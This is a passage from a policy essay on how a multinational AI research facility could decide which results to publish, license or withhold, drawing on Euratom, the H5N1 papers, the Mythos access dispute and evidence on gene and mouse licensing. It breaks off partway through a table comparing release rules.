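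Hazardous discoveries differ in how long they stay dangerous. A software flaw stops being dangerous once everyone has installed the repair, so its publication only needs to be delayed, but the recipe for a poison stays dangerous indefinitely. Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins gave an example of the second kind in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). Their company's drug-design software normally penalized toxic molecules. When they made it reward toxicity instead, it proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. They published the warning but withheld some of the details.

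### Two tiers in one facility

*CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes how a single facility could have both open and closed parts. Most research would take place in an open lower tier with basic security. This tier would include work on interpretability (explaining how a model reaches its answers) and products that companies build on the facility's models.

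A secured upper tier would hold any model whose capabilities exceed risk thresholds that the facility sets, similar to those that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already had. It would also house some defensive projects, such as automated cybersecurity, and a unit that assesses risks from the facility's own models and from others, and warns the relevant authorities. This unit would be independent of regulators so that companies would be less afraid to report problems to it.

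Juijn and colleagues take their security levels from the American research organisation RAND:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough resources of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading cyber powers, in most standard operations | $10 million |
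| SL5 | Leading cyber powers, in most top-priority operations | $1 billion |

The lower tier would have SL1 or SL2 and the upper tier SL3 or SL4. Juijn and colleagues expect a multi-billion-euro project to attract attackers with up to $10 million to spend, but they initially require only SL3 for the weights, which should stop attackers with about $1 million. They accept that the facility may eventually need SL5.

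The plan is unusually explicit about refusing some members access to results. A government would have to meet strict cybersecurity requirements before it could see upper-tier research, and a country that joined later might also have to meet standards on the rule of law and civil freedoms. A member refused access could still receive a share of the facility's income in return for its contribution, because the plan suggests distributing benefits through something like shareholdings.

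Juijn and colleagues think the facility should build on companies' open models if these continue to match the best closed ones. If it becomes clear that the next generation could help someone make a biological weapon, they think the facility should train its own closed models and keep only smaller ones open. They also think it might begin with the first approach and move to a mixture. In 2024 they judged that existing open models were probably safe to leave open.

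LAION's petition had also asked for graded security inside an open facility, but it included no rule for dangerous models. Capability thresholds provide one, though they work less well for methods, which have no test score. A team in the lower tier might also discover something dangerous by accident, and by the time anyone moved it to the higher tier, it would have spent weeks on weakly protected computers.

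*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure for making such decisions. One expert board would check that the work fits the facility's mission, and another would advise on scaling and deployment. Member countries would keep ultimate control, so they could overrule the experts in either direction. Tiered membership would let the facility admit more countries without giving all of them its sensitive technology.

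### A single closed laboratory

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a much stricter arrangement in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only institution that could develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on its development by everyone else. It would be highly secure and focus on safety, and all signatories would share the benefits. Companies could keep building narrow systems for particular tasks. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately do not address whether states would agree to this.

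A closed laboratory keeps all its models inside, so nobody has to sort them into tiers, but very few people can check its work. It would still need a release procedure, because its members can't share in the benefits unless it releases something, such as a drug, a safety technique or access to a model.

Of the draft treaties that would restrict AI worldwide, the one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has the clearest rule on publication. It would ban research that brings superintelligence closer, including much of the work on making training more efficient. Members couldn't help others with banned research, including by teaching or publishing. A new international body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision. The draft doesn't set up a joint laboratory to build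 advanced models, so it provides little guidance on who may license such a laboratory's results.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, includes a joint laboratory, GUARD, which could train larger models than anyone else. The draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) also combines limits on training with a joint safety laboratory. Both go into much more detail on who may train a model than on who may publish what the laboratory learns. Neither appears to have a procedure for cases where a scientist wants to publish a paper and a member state objects. This is a serious omission because a research laboratory would face the question nearly every week.

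### Euratom's licences and secrecy grades

The Euratom Treaty of 1957 already combines shared licences with secrecy. It founded a European community for civil nuclear energy with its own research programme, and its chapter on information contains the rules for both.

Under Articles 12 to 17, member states, companies and individuals can get non-exclusive licences to Euratom's patents if they can use the inventions effectively. They pay for the licence and may have to keep the accompanying information secret. If an applicant can't agree terms with the European Commission, the EU Court of Justice can set them. The Commission must also share what Euratom learns but doesn't patent, though it can require recipients to keep it confidential. Article 17 also allows compulsory licences to patents that others own, if nuclear research or industry needs them and negotiation has failed.

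Articles 24 to 27 of the Euratom Treaty cover secrecy. If the Commission thinks that disclosing a result of Euratom's research could harm the defence interests of one or more member states, it gives the result a provisional security grade. It immediately informs all the member states, which have three months to ask for the same grade, a different one or none. The highest grade that any state requests then applies. After that, only a unanimous vote of the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can change it.

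This procedure strongly favours secrecy. Suppose each government has an independent 10 percent chance of wanting to classify a harmless result. The chance that at least one wants to is 41 percent with five members and 94 percent with 27. If five members decided by majority vote instead, the chance of classification would be under 1 percent. Governments talk to each other, so the real figures would differ, but the rule becomes more likely to keep harmless results secret as a facility gains members. A majority vote, however, could overrule the one state that has correctly spotted a danger.

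Under Euratom, all member governments receive even results with a security grade. Each can require the Commission to license such a result to the state or to a company on its territory, provided the licensee follows the security measures. Euratom is therefore a precedent for keeping results secret from outsiders, but not from the states that fund the research. The test for grading a result also applies only to defence interests, so it might not cover a result that is mainly useful to criminals.

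Under the treaty, a state that gets an inventor's patent application classified may have to compensate the inventor under its national law. This is sensible, because a government that has to pay for secrecy has some reason to ask for less of it. But the system never had to handle anything as difficult as a frontier AI model, because members largely kept their most sensitive nuclear work in national programmes.

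### Two influenza papers

The best-known recent attempt to withhold scientific results concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely spreads between people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health found that modified viruses could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam had submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had submitted its paper to *Nature*.

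The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The government would find a way to give those details to scientists and health officials who needed them. The board could only advise, but both journals were willing to delay publication if such a system existed.

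Nobody managed to build a system for sharing the withheld details only with approved people. At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2012, experts couldn't agree on who would hold the details, who would qualify to see them, and on what conditions. American law made such a system harder to build. Export controls exempt published research but would have covered the withheld details, so officials might have needed licences to send them abroad. Freedom of information law also makes it difficult to give an unclassified document to some people and refuse it to others.

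Redaction also raised a question of fairness to contributors. Fouchier had started from a strain found in Indonesia, where H5N1 was killing people. Countries had recently agreed through the WHO to provide virus samples in exchange for a share of the benefits, and a redacted paper could have kept the results from a country that had supplied the virus. The WHO meeting concluded that the journals should publish both papers in full after a delay.

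The American board looked at revised versions in March and changed its advice. It supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revisions made clear that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, and the board had heard more about how the mutations might help health officials to recognise dangerous strains. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the organisers had tilted the meeting towards publication. The new evidence and the way the meeting was run may both have influenced the decision. New evidence is a good reason for a board to change its advice, but this one also had no workable alternative to full publication left.

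The Dutch government then required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the revised paper to *Science* in the United States. He threatened to send it without one, but then applied and got the licence in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. A Dutch court held in 2013 that the government had been right to require a licence. In 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside without deciding whether Fouchier had needed one.

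The case shows how little a funder can do if it starts late. Fouchier had already described his main result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board gave its advice. The United States had paid for the work but had no power over a paper from Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, which did, became involved only at the end. A joint facility could avoid much of this by reviewing risky projects before they begin and writing one procedure that binds all its members.

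### Europe's wait for Mythos 5

Companies now run a version of the system that the influenza scientists lacked. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could outperform humans at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It offered a preview only to selected organisations, none of them an EU agency. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of organisations at about 200.

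In May, thirty members of the European Parliament called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model. On 1 June Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the company had agreed. Before getting access, however, the EU had to show that it could protect the model. Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, quotes a source close to the talks who wanted "an appropriate framework guaranteeing secure access".

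On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, for every foreign national, including the company's foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that, to comply, the company had to switch off both models for all customers. The government's letter didn't specify the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the bypass revealed no capabilities that other public models lacked.

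Two weeks later the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, Euronews reported in *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to look for security risks and report malicious activity. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose them. Some European politicians called this power a "kill switch".

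ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, a little over three months after Anthropic had agreed in principle. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out that the agency was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, since ENISA already had access to OpenAI's earlier models and the American order accounts for some of the delay. But it suggests that a facility should vet its users before it has anything to share with them.

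The model ENISA received may also have been out of date already. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA didn't get that version, which the company reserved for verified organisations. The newer model appeared within three months, which is a short time for a security review.

The EU hadn't paid for Mythos, so its case differs from that of a funder that couldn't see its own results. It also had leverage that few outsiders have, because since 2 August the AI Act has allowed the Commission to demand access to models like this one. The Commission hasn't disclosed whether that power made a difference. Members of a joint facility would have a better claim to access, but the host government could cut them off too, with an order like the American one.

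### What a review procedure has to settle

The facility needs someone to classify results, but everyone who could do it has a stake in the decision. Scientists want to publish, companies want to keep rivals out, and defence ministries may want the results for themselves. The facility could let its safety staff stop any release for a few weeks, and then have a standing panel of scientists and security officials from several member states decide whether the result should stay restricted. A temporary stop has to be easy to impose, as it is under Euratom, because a mistaken release cannot be undone. A lasting restriction should require more support than a request from one government.

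The panel also needs a test. One option is a capability threshold, based on whether a model can do something dangerous, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. The other is to consider how much the release would add to what people can already get. Anthropic used this second test to argue against the American order, and it is the better one for most results, since there is little point in hiding what anyone can download. But if every laboratory justifies its own release by saying it adds only a little, the total can still become dangerous. One way to address this is to use the threshold to decide which results go to the panel, and to let the panel compare them with what is already public.

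People who disagree with the panel should be able to appeal. A state could do so through the facility's council, but scientists, and companies whose products depend on a result, also need a way to appeal. They can't argue against reasons they haven't seen, so the panel would have to give them at least an outline. The judges hearing the appeal would need security clearance and a deadline of perhaps two months. Fouchier's dispute lasted three years after his paper came out and never reached a final answer.

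Restrictions should normally expire automatically. Under Euratom, a result stays secret until all the governments agree to release it, so a single government can block release indefinitely. A joint AI facility could let each restriction lapse after a year unless the panel renews it. It could also review a restriction early whenever someone else publishes an equivalent result. The panel would have to keep renewing the restriction on a recipe that will still be dangerous in thirty years.

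If one member publishes anyway, no penalty can undo the release. The others could suspend that member's access to the secured tier, keep its share of the income or claim damages, but a government that expects to gain more than it loses will accept these penalties. Not giving members copies of the most dangerous outputs is more effective. They would use the model through an API and read the panel's findings without holding anything they could post online. This arrangement does less to protect a method. The treaty should also deal with national freedom of information laws, since a court could otherwise order a member to publish something its government had promised to protect.

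### Sorting the four outputs

The laboratory would test the general model before anyone outside could use it. If the model exceeded the threshold, its weights would stay in the secured tier, and firms and researchers in the five states would use it through an API that refuses dangerous requests. The laboratory would publish the test results but not the test questions. A state with weak security would get the same API access as every other state, so it would lose less than it might fear. If the model fell below the threshold, or added little to the open models already available, the laboratory could release it.

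The panel should consider the training method together with the model. If the laboratory published the method, there would be little point in guarding the weights. But other scientists would want the method more than any other output. The laboratory might teach it to a small number of people in each member state who work at approved sites, and review the restriction every few months, because another team could well find the same method. The restriction would also have to start early, because a member of the team might give a talk about the method before it reached the panel.

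The panel should look more closely at the molecules the laboratory rejected than at the drug candidate. The candidate is meant to cure people, so the panel could clear it within days and leave the rest to the patent lawyers. But a search for a safe drug also produces a list of unsafe molecules, perhaps with a predicted toxicity for each, and scientists often publish such data alongside their papers.

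The laboratory would keep the tool that finds security flaws and share only the repairs, as it could under a member-only licence. It would report each flaw privately to whoever maintains the software and publish it once a repair was available. Security researchers commonly allow about 90 days for this. No member's intelligence service would get a copy of the tool, although it would probably ask for one on the grounds that its government had paid a fifth of the cost. The treaty would also need a rule for flaws that nobody can repair, such as those in an old hospital scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business. The laboratory would have to either keep such a flaw secret until every hospital had replaced its scanner, or warn the hospitals, knowing that the warning would probably leak.

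## Whether companies will join, pay and use the results

The five states can write any of these rules into their treaty, but they can't make a company sign it. A joint facility will probably want companies' money, their data, such as medical images or factory records, and their engineers who have already trained a large model. It also needs companies afterwards to turn the results into products.

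People who favour exclusive rights argue that a company won't contribute to a laboratory whose results its competitors can use for free, because its directors would have to justify the spending to shareholders. NIH's decision to drop its reasonable-pricing clause fits this view.

Their opponents agree that a company wants an advantage, but think it can get one without exclusive rights. Engineers who work at the laboratory learn what succeeds and fails months before a paper appears, and they get to know the people their employer would like to hire. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argued that a firm needs research experience of its own to recognise and use what outsiders discover. On that view, a company may sensibly pay for research that anyone can read. Opponents add that exclusive rights keep other firms from building on the result.

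Both sides could be right, because one is talking mainly about who pays for research and the other about who uses it later. Exclusive rights might attract a large sponsor but leave the results with fewer users.

### The European Future AI Initiative

A new European laboratory may soon provide some evidence of whether companies will join, pay and use the results. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. The laboratory pools public computing capacity and private investment, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) describes it as a non-profit with private commitments of €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries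 team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027.

Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) puts EFAI's public computing at 100 million GPU hours a year. AI agents wrote the article from a French news report, so this figure is less reliable than the others. (A GPU is the type of processor that trains most AI models.) That equals about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. Training the larger 2025 version of Apertus, the Swiss public model, would take roughly 8.8 million GPU hours, so EFAI could do about eleven such training runs a year if it did nothing else. LAION's petition had asked for at least 100,000 chips. EFAI's capacity seems better suited to testing new designs than to exceeding the largest companies' computing power, and Le Fil IA reports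 that it will study new architectures, such as models of the physical world.

If we assume that a GPU hour costs €2 to rent, the public computing would be worth €200 million a year, while the private commitments average €160 million. The states would be contributing somewhat more than the private partners, but Paperjam's *IA* reports that each state's exact commitment has not yet been set.

The private partners haven't paid the €800 million yet either. Earlier European pledges were hard to verify. Communications of the ACM's *Can EU's €200B InvestAI Initiative Close Europe's AI Gap* reports that a group of companies and investors pledged €150 billion to European AI, but the group's spokeswoman would say only that the main investors "stand ready to activate" the money. EFAI's private commitments are much smaller and cover five years, which should make them easier to check.

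EFAI's backers call it an open research laboratory. Even if all the money arrives, what it shows about companies' willingness to fund open research will depend on what the private partners get for it. A company might support a laboratory that publishes its papers, expecting early use of its models, but refuse to support one that lets competitors download the weights. The €800 million is therefore good evidence that private partners will support a non-profit, but weaker evidence that they will pay for open weights.

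The terms for start-ups may matter as much as those for papers. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* describes the seven-state venture as a collaboration to foster new European start-ups. An earlier plan by France, Germany and the Commission for a European Frontier AI Initiative, which looks like EFAI's forerunner, had a similar aim. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that 30 leading researchers supported the plan and that it had a launch date in late March. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* explains that the planned organisation would hand over the companies it had incubated once "private capital can take over". It lists intellectual property among the practical concerns the partners would have to manage.

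Investors who expect shares in the start-ups may not mind if papers are published openly. But if each start-up takes an exclusive licence to the best method its founders developed, investors get most of the value even though the papers are public. EFAI's founders should therefore decide early who may start a company based on the laboratory's work, whether the states receive shares in it, and whether a second company can license the same method.

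Companies also offered money for their own projects at the Paris summit. According to Hürriyet Daily News, 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion, nearly four times the private commitments to EFAI. Separately, BMW, Mistral and Siemens agreed to develop AI models for designing vehicles and simulating their safety. Companies presumably expect to control much of the results of such work. The comparison with EFAI is imperfect because a firm can value a project for its subject as well as for the rights to its results, but it suggests that a general laboratory has to compete for corporate money with projects much closer to a company's products.

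### Two teams sequence the human genome

Economists have better evidence from biology, where a public project and a private company sequenced the same genome at the same time under different rules.

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 as an international effort funded mainly by governments and charities. In 1996 its leaders met in Bermuda and agreed that participating laboratories would put new stretches of DNA sequence into public databases, preferably within 24 hours, for anyone to use. These Bermuda Principles let laboratories in different countries see what the others had finished, and made it harder for anyone to patent the sequences. They also gave the scientists who produced the data almost no time to work with it before others could.

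In 1998, the American company Celera began competing with the public project to sequence the human genome. It published its draft genome in 2001 but controlled the data by contract. Academics could consult the data under restrictions, while companies needed a licence to use them commercially. By 2003, the public project had sequenced the genes that only Celera had sequenced before, so Celera's control over any gene lasted two years at most.

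The economist Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used this overlap to measure the effect of the restrictions. Celera had held nearly 1,700 of the roughly 28,000 genes in her data. Those genes had 20 to 30 percent less later research and product development, measured by publications and diagnostic tests, than genes that had been public from the start. Because Celera might have held less interesting genes to begin with, Williams also followed individual genes over time, and found that research on them increased once the public project released them. The gap had still not closed by the end of the decade, perhaps because scientists had by then built up tools and knowledge around other genes.

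This is strong evidence that exclusivity reduces later use, but Celera's history also supports the claim that companies will pay for early knowledge. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access to data they knew would soon be free. But the business didn't last. Celera turned to developing drugs and released its data to the public in 2005.

Drug companies have paid to make genetic data open. In 1999 ten of them joined the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, in the SNP Consortium, which had a budget of about $45 million to map common differences in human DNA and publish them without patents. The companies needed the map for their own research and didn't want to buy it from a small firm that made one first. None of them planned to sell the map, so it was easier to give away. AI companies may be willing to share a benchmark or a cleaned dataset for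 similar reasons, but they sell access to their models, so the precedent is weaker for model weights.

Celera's restrictions resemble the likely restrictions on an AI model quite closely. If copyright in weights is as doubtful as Henderson and Lemley argue, a facility would have to rely on contracts and control of the data, as Celera did. One difference is that scientists can come back to a gene after two years, whereas a model may have no commercial value left by then. On the other hand, a researcher who can't get one model can often use another, while a particular gene had no substitute. The 20 to 30 percent figure is therefore a reasonable starting point for AI, with a wide margin on either side.

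### Gene patents, engineered mice and Norwegian professors

Patents on genes seem to have done much less harm. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) studied roughly 1,500 American patent applications that claimed human genes. Patented genes had attracted more research even before anyone patented them, so simply comparing them with unpatented genes would mislead. Sampat and Williams instead compared genes in successful applications with genes in rejected ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners grant applications more readily than others, which makes the outcome partly a matter of luck. With both methods, they found no important effect of the patents on later research or products.

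Sampat and Williams discuss disclosure as one explanation. A patent application makes the gene's sequence public, and academic scientists often continue their research without asking the owner. Celera's customers, by contrast, had to accept its conditions before using the data. For an AI facility, this suggests that patenting a published training method would do less damage than keeping the method secret. However, the company would probably still prefer secrecy, because it could seldom tell whether a rival was infringing the patent.

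Engineered mice are a closer match to AI models, since scientists use both to make further discoveries. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two important technologies for altering mice. One produced animals prone to cancer, and the other, called Cre-lox, let scientists switch off a gene in chosen tissues. DuPont limited how academics could share the animals and wanted rights in discoveries made with them. In 1998 and 1999 it signed agreements with the NIH that gave academic scientists much easier access, though companies still had to negotiate.

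*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared research that built on these mice, before and after the agreements, with research on engineered mice that the agreements didn't affect. Easier access brought in scientists who had not worked with the mice before and led to research in a wider range of directions. Scientists also created no fewer new mice, even though openness could have reduced the reward for making them.

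The agreements combined free academic use with commercial licensing, much as GPT-NL, the Dutch language model, does. The result is encouraging for that arrangement. But most of the people creating new mice were academics, who had little to lose from the change, so the result doesn't show that a company would keep training new models on the same terms.

Celera had already sequenced its genes and DuPont already had its patents when the restrictions ended. The comparisons are therefore much better evidence about the use of existing results than about whether a company would have invested if it had known that it would lose control.

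In *University Innovation and the Professor's Privilege*, Hvide and Jones (2018) studied the effort that goes into producing results. Until 2003, Norwegian professors owned their inventions outright. A reform then gave ownership to the universities, and professors typically kept about a third of the income. Hvide and Jones used national records of workers, companies and patents to compare university researchers with Norwegians whom the reform did not affect, including people with similar education. After the reform, the rates at which university researchers started companies and filed patents both fell by about half. The remaining start-ups and patents were also of lower quality on average.

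One could combine this finding with Williams's. Suppose exclusive rights cut later use of each result by 25 percent. Granting them would then be worthwhile only if it raised the number of results by more than a third, since four results used at 75 percent are worth the same as three used in full. The required increase would be 25 percent if the loss were 20 percent, and 43 percent if it were 30 percent. Norwegian professors produced about twice as many patents and start-ups when they owned the rights, an increase that would be well above all three thresholds.

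However, Norway's reform didn't test exclusive rights against open ones. It changed only whether the professor or the university could exclude other users and received most of the income. The study supports giving a large share to the people whose effort matters most, but it doesn't show how much less they would do if they could publish freely, keep their jobs and sell services based on the result. At an AI facility, the study is most relevant to scientists who might found a start-up. If the facility takes two thirds of their income from the start-up, fewer of them may found one.

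The break-even figure is still useful for bargaining. A company that asks for exclusive rights should be able to explain why the facility would produce at least a third more by working with it than with a partner that accepted open terms.

### Do businesses use open models?

Many companies are willing to work on open models. ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley* reports that the German company Aleph Alpha joined OpenEuroLLM, the European consortium for open language models. A co-founder of Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory that the American chipmaker AMD had bought for $665 million, agreed to lead the consortium with a Czech computational linguist. They joined knowing that the models, software and data would be open. But EU money helped pay for the work, so their participation doesn't show that they would have paid for it themselves.

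The consortium released its first official model, Prelude 9B, on 3 December 2026. *Europe's OpenEuroLLM Releases Prelude 9B, Its First Fully Open AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it published the weights, training data, code and training logs under the Apache 2.0 licence, as Apertus does. The team trained the model on 1,024 GPUs at an Italian public supercomputer. Its architecture closely follows Qwen3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A publicly funded European team has therefore built directly on a foreign company's release, and both European companies and Alibaba can now build on Prelude.

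Businesses won't necessarily choose a model just because they are free to use it. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many models. Closed models handled about 80 percent of the traffic, at an average price around six times that of open models, even though open models often performed nearly as well. Customers may have been paying for small differences in quality, or for reliability and a familiar supplier. OpenRouter's users are mostly developers, and a bank with strict rules on customer data might choose differently.

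Those figures are from 2025, and the balance has shifted since. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) describes a report in which Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, found that open models are gaining on closed ones in cost, capability and adoption. Mozilla has long campaigned for open source, but its finding is plausible because open models have improved quickly.

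A facility may still have work to do after it publishes a model's weights. A small manufacturer with no AI engineers needs someone to run the model, answer its questions and take responsibility when the model fails. A member company could sell that service without owning the model, which gives it a commercial reason to join an open facility, but it will have to compete with anyone else who downloads the weights.

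### What companies fear exposing

A company may worry more about the knowledge it brings into a laboratory than about the results produced there. Its engineers know which experiments failed, how the company cleans its data and which techniques keep a large training run stable. This knowledge is background IP, but no inventory can list all of it, and a competitor's engineer could learn some of it in casual conversation.

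American chipmakers had the same problem in 1987, when fourteen of them set up a research consortium called Sematech. The federal government paid about $100 million a year and the members matched it, with each company's fee based on its chip sales. *Sematech: Purpose and Performance* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that the members had planned to develop manufacturing processes together but were reluctant to share what they knew with direct competitors. The consortium moved towards helping their shared equipment suppliers, and some members disliked the change and left.

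Sematech shows that rivals will pay substantial sums for shared research but may steer it away from the knowledge they compete on. At an AI facility, companies would probably agree more easily on testing tools, datasets or software for new chips than on how to train the best general model. That might suit a laboratory for basic research, but it would disappoint member states that had hoped for a frontier model.

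The facility can reduce the exposure by starting from a model that is already open, so that no company has to contribute its own. A company that does contribute one could keep the weights on its own machines and let the facility's scientists use the model through an API, though this would prevent research on the model's internals. The partners could also list, before work begins, which methods they will not share, as Horizon Europe's rules allow. Engineers could still reveal what they know in conversation, so a company with a large technical lead may reasonably decide to contribute money and computing but not its best people.

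Companies can give a laboratory useful things without revealing much about their methods. In October 2026 the European Commission launched the RAISE scheme. Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind, Sanofi and others made initial commitments to support AI in science, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). They can contribute software licences, computing, data or access to their models, and must pledge support beyond their direct commercial interests. But scientists who learn on a company's tools may become its customers, and giving access to a finished model reveals far less than sharing the methods used to build it. The scheme is therefore little evidence of whether these companies would share their methods.

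### What the facility can offer

Besides full ownership, the facility can offer companies early access to results, an exclusive licence limited to one field, computing time, and the right to own improvements.

Early access can be worth a great deal in a market where products become outdated within months. The table shows the share of a result's lifetime commercial value that falls within the head start, assuming that value halves at regular intervals.

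| Time for value to halve | 3-month head start | 6-month head start | 12-month head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| 1 year | 16% | 29% | 50% |
| 5 years | 3% | 7% | 13% |

If a model loses half its value every six months, a company with a year's head start gets three quarters of what full exclusivity would have given it. In a negotiation, the states could offer a head start of three or six months and still publish the weights afterwards. But everyone else goes without the model during the same valuable period, so three months is probably a better opening offer than twelve. For the drug candidate, which nobody can sell for years, a short head start is worth almost nothing.

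The drug needs an exclusive licence, which can be limited to one field. The Paris pledges suggest how this might work for AI. BMW or Siemens might pay for an exclusive right to adapt a model for vehicle safety, while hospitals and universities remained free to use it for anything else. The cost of safety certification could justify such a licence for cars, as the cost of trials does for the drug. But an exclusive licence to BMW would be politically difficult because it would shut out French and Italian carmakers whose governments helped to pay. A field restriction is also hard to enforce once the weights are public, so the facility would have to keep the general model behind an API or license only a specialised version.

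Computing time attracts start-ups, which often lack the cash to rent it, but it can't do much to repay large sponsors. At €2 per GPU hour, EFAI's private partners would need 80 million hours a year to recover the €160 million they are due to contribute annually. That would take four fifths of the public computing and leave little for the laboratory. Large companies can also rent processors elsewhere, so they have no reason to value EFAI's hours above the market price unless the hours come with scientists who can help them use the machines.

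The facility would give up least by letting companies own their improvements. Under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, a company can take the model, train it on its own customers' data and sell the result on closed terms, while the original stays open to everybody. DuPont did roughly the opposite when it asked for rights in what scientists discovered with its mice, and research on that case suggests that the facility should avoid such claims. A copyleft licence would keep later versions open too, if it were enforceable for model weights, but companies with valuable private data might then stay away. With a permissive licence, the states would have to accept that some of their most successful results will end up in products they don't control.

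The invented laboratory might sensibly start by offering the company three months of early access to the general model, the right to sell services based on it, and ownership of anything the company adds later. The drug would go to whichever firm made the best offer for an exclusive licence with deadlines. The company would probably also ask for the training method, because a head start would help it most there. The laboratory could reasonably agree to a short delay before publication, but permanent secrecy would deprive the states of much of what they had paid for.

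Companies shouldn't be promised a licence to the tool that finds security flaws in return for funding. If a review panel can restrict a hazardous result, a licence promised beforehand may be worthless, and a company that has already paid for it will press the panel to approve the release. The contract should state that the panel's decisions override any licence and specify what the company gets back if its licence is overridden.

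### How to find out

Companies' bids are better evidence of the terms they need than their own statements, because a company that would join on open terms may still say it needs exclusivity in the hope of getting it. The facility could describe a project and invite companies to bid twice, once for exclusive rights and once for three months of early access, before announcing which terms it will use. If the bids are similar, the states can publish the results after three months without losing much money.

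EFAI could go further and choose the terms of some projects by lottery. Suppose it had 40 similar projects and offered exclusive licences on 20 of them and early access on the rest. If 70 percent of the first group found a corporate sponsor and 40 percent of the second did, the difference would be barely distinguishable from chance. Detecting a smaller difference would require more projects. The laboratory would also have to follow the results for several years and count the products and papers that built on them, including those by outsiders, because a result with a sponsor may still have fewer users. Companies might dislike the lottery, and ministers almost certainly would. But it would give the drafters of the next treaty better evidence than studies of genes and mice.

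Renewals would be informative even without an experiment. A company may make its first contribution to please a government or appear at a summit. If it pays again after five years, even though it has seen competitors use the same published results, it probably considers membership worth the money. The facility should publish how much each partner promised, how much it paid and what rights it received in return.

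## Whether withholding results slows the spread of dangerous capabilities

Withholding a result is worthwhile only if others don't soon reach the same capability or copy it. When the review panel restricts a result, a company may lose a licence it was promised. If another laboratory then publishes an equally good model three months later, the facility has upset a sponsor and kept a useful product from hospitals for little benefit.

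Both sides accept that condition but disagree about whether it holds. Uren (June 2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had come so close to the best closed ones that restricting Anthropic's Mythos no longer kept its hacking abilities from attackers. Supporters of withholding reply that a few months' delay still gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities.

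### Four routes out of a laboratory

Publishing a model's weights spreads its capabilities fastest, because anyone with suitable computers can run the model the same day. Publishing a method spreads capabilities more slowly, because only people with engineers and processors can use it to train a model, but they can use it in every later model too. Outsiders with nothing more than an account can also copy a model's abilities by using it.

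The fourth route is theft by hackers or insiders. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets to benefit firms in China. Weights shared with trusted users can also leak. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later.

The four release rules close different routes:

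| Route | Open publication | Member-only licence | Ownership by the maker | Restricted release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Open | Closed | The owner decides | Closed for hazardous models |
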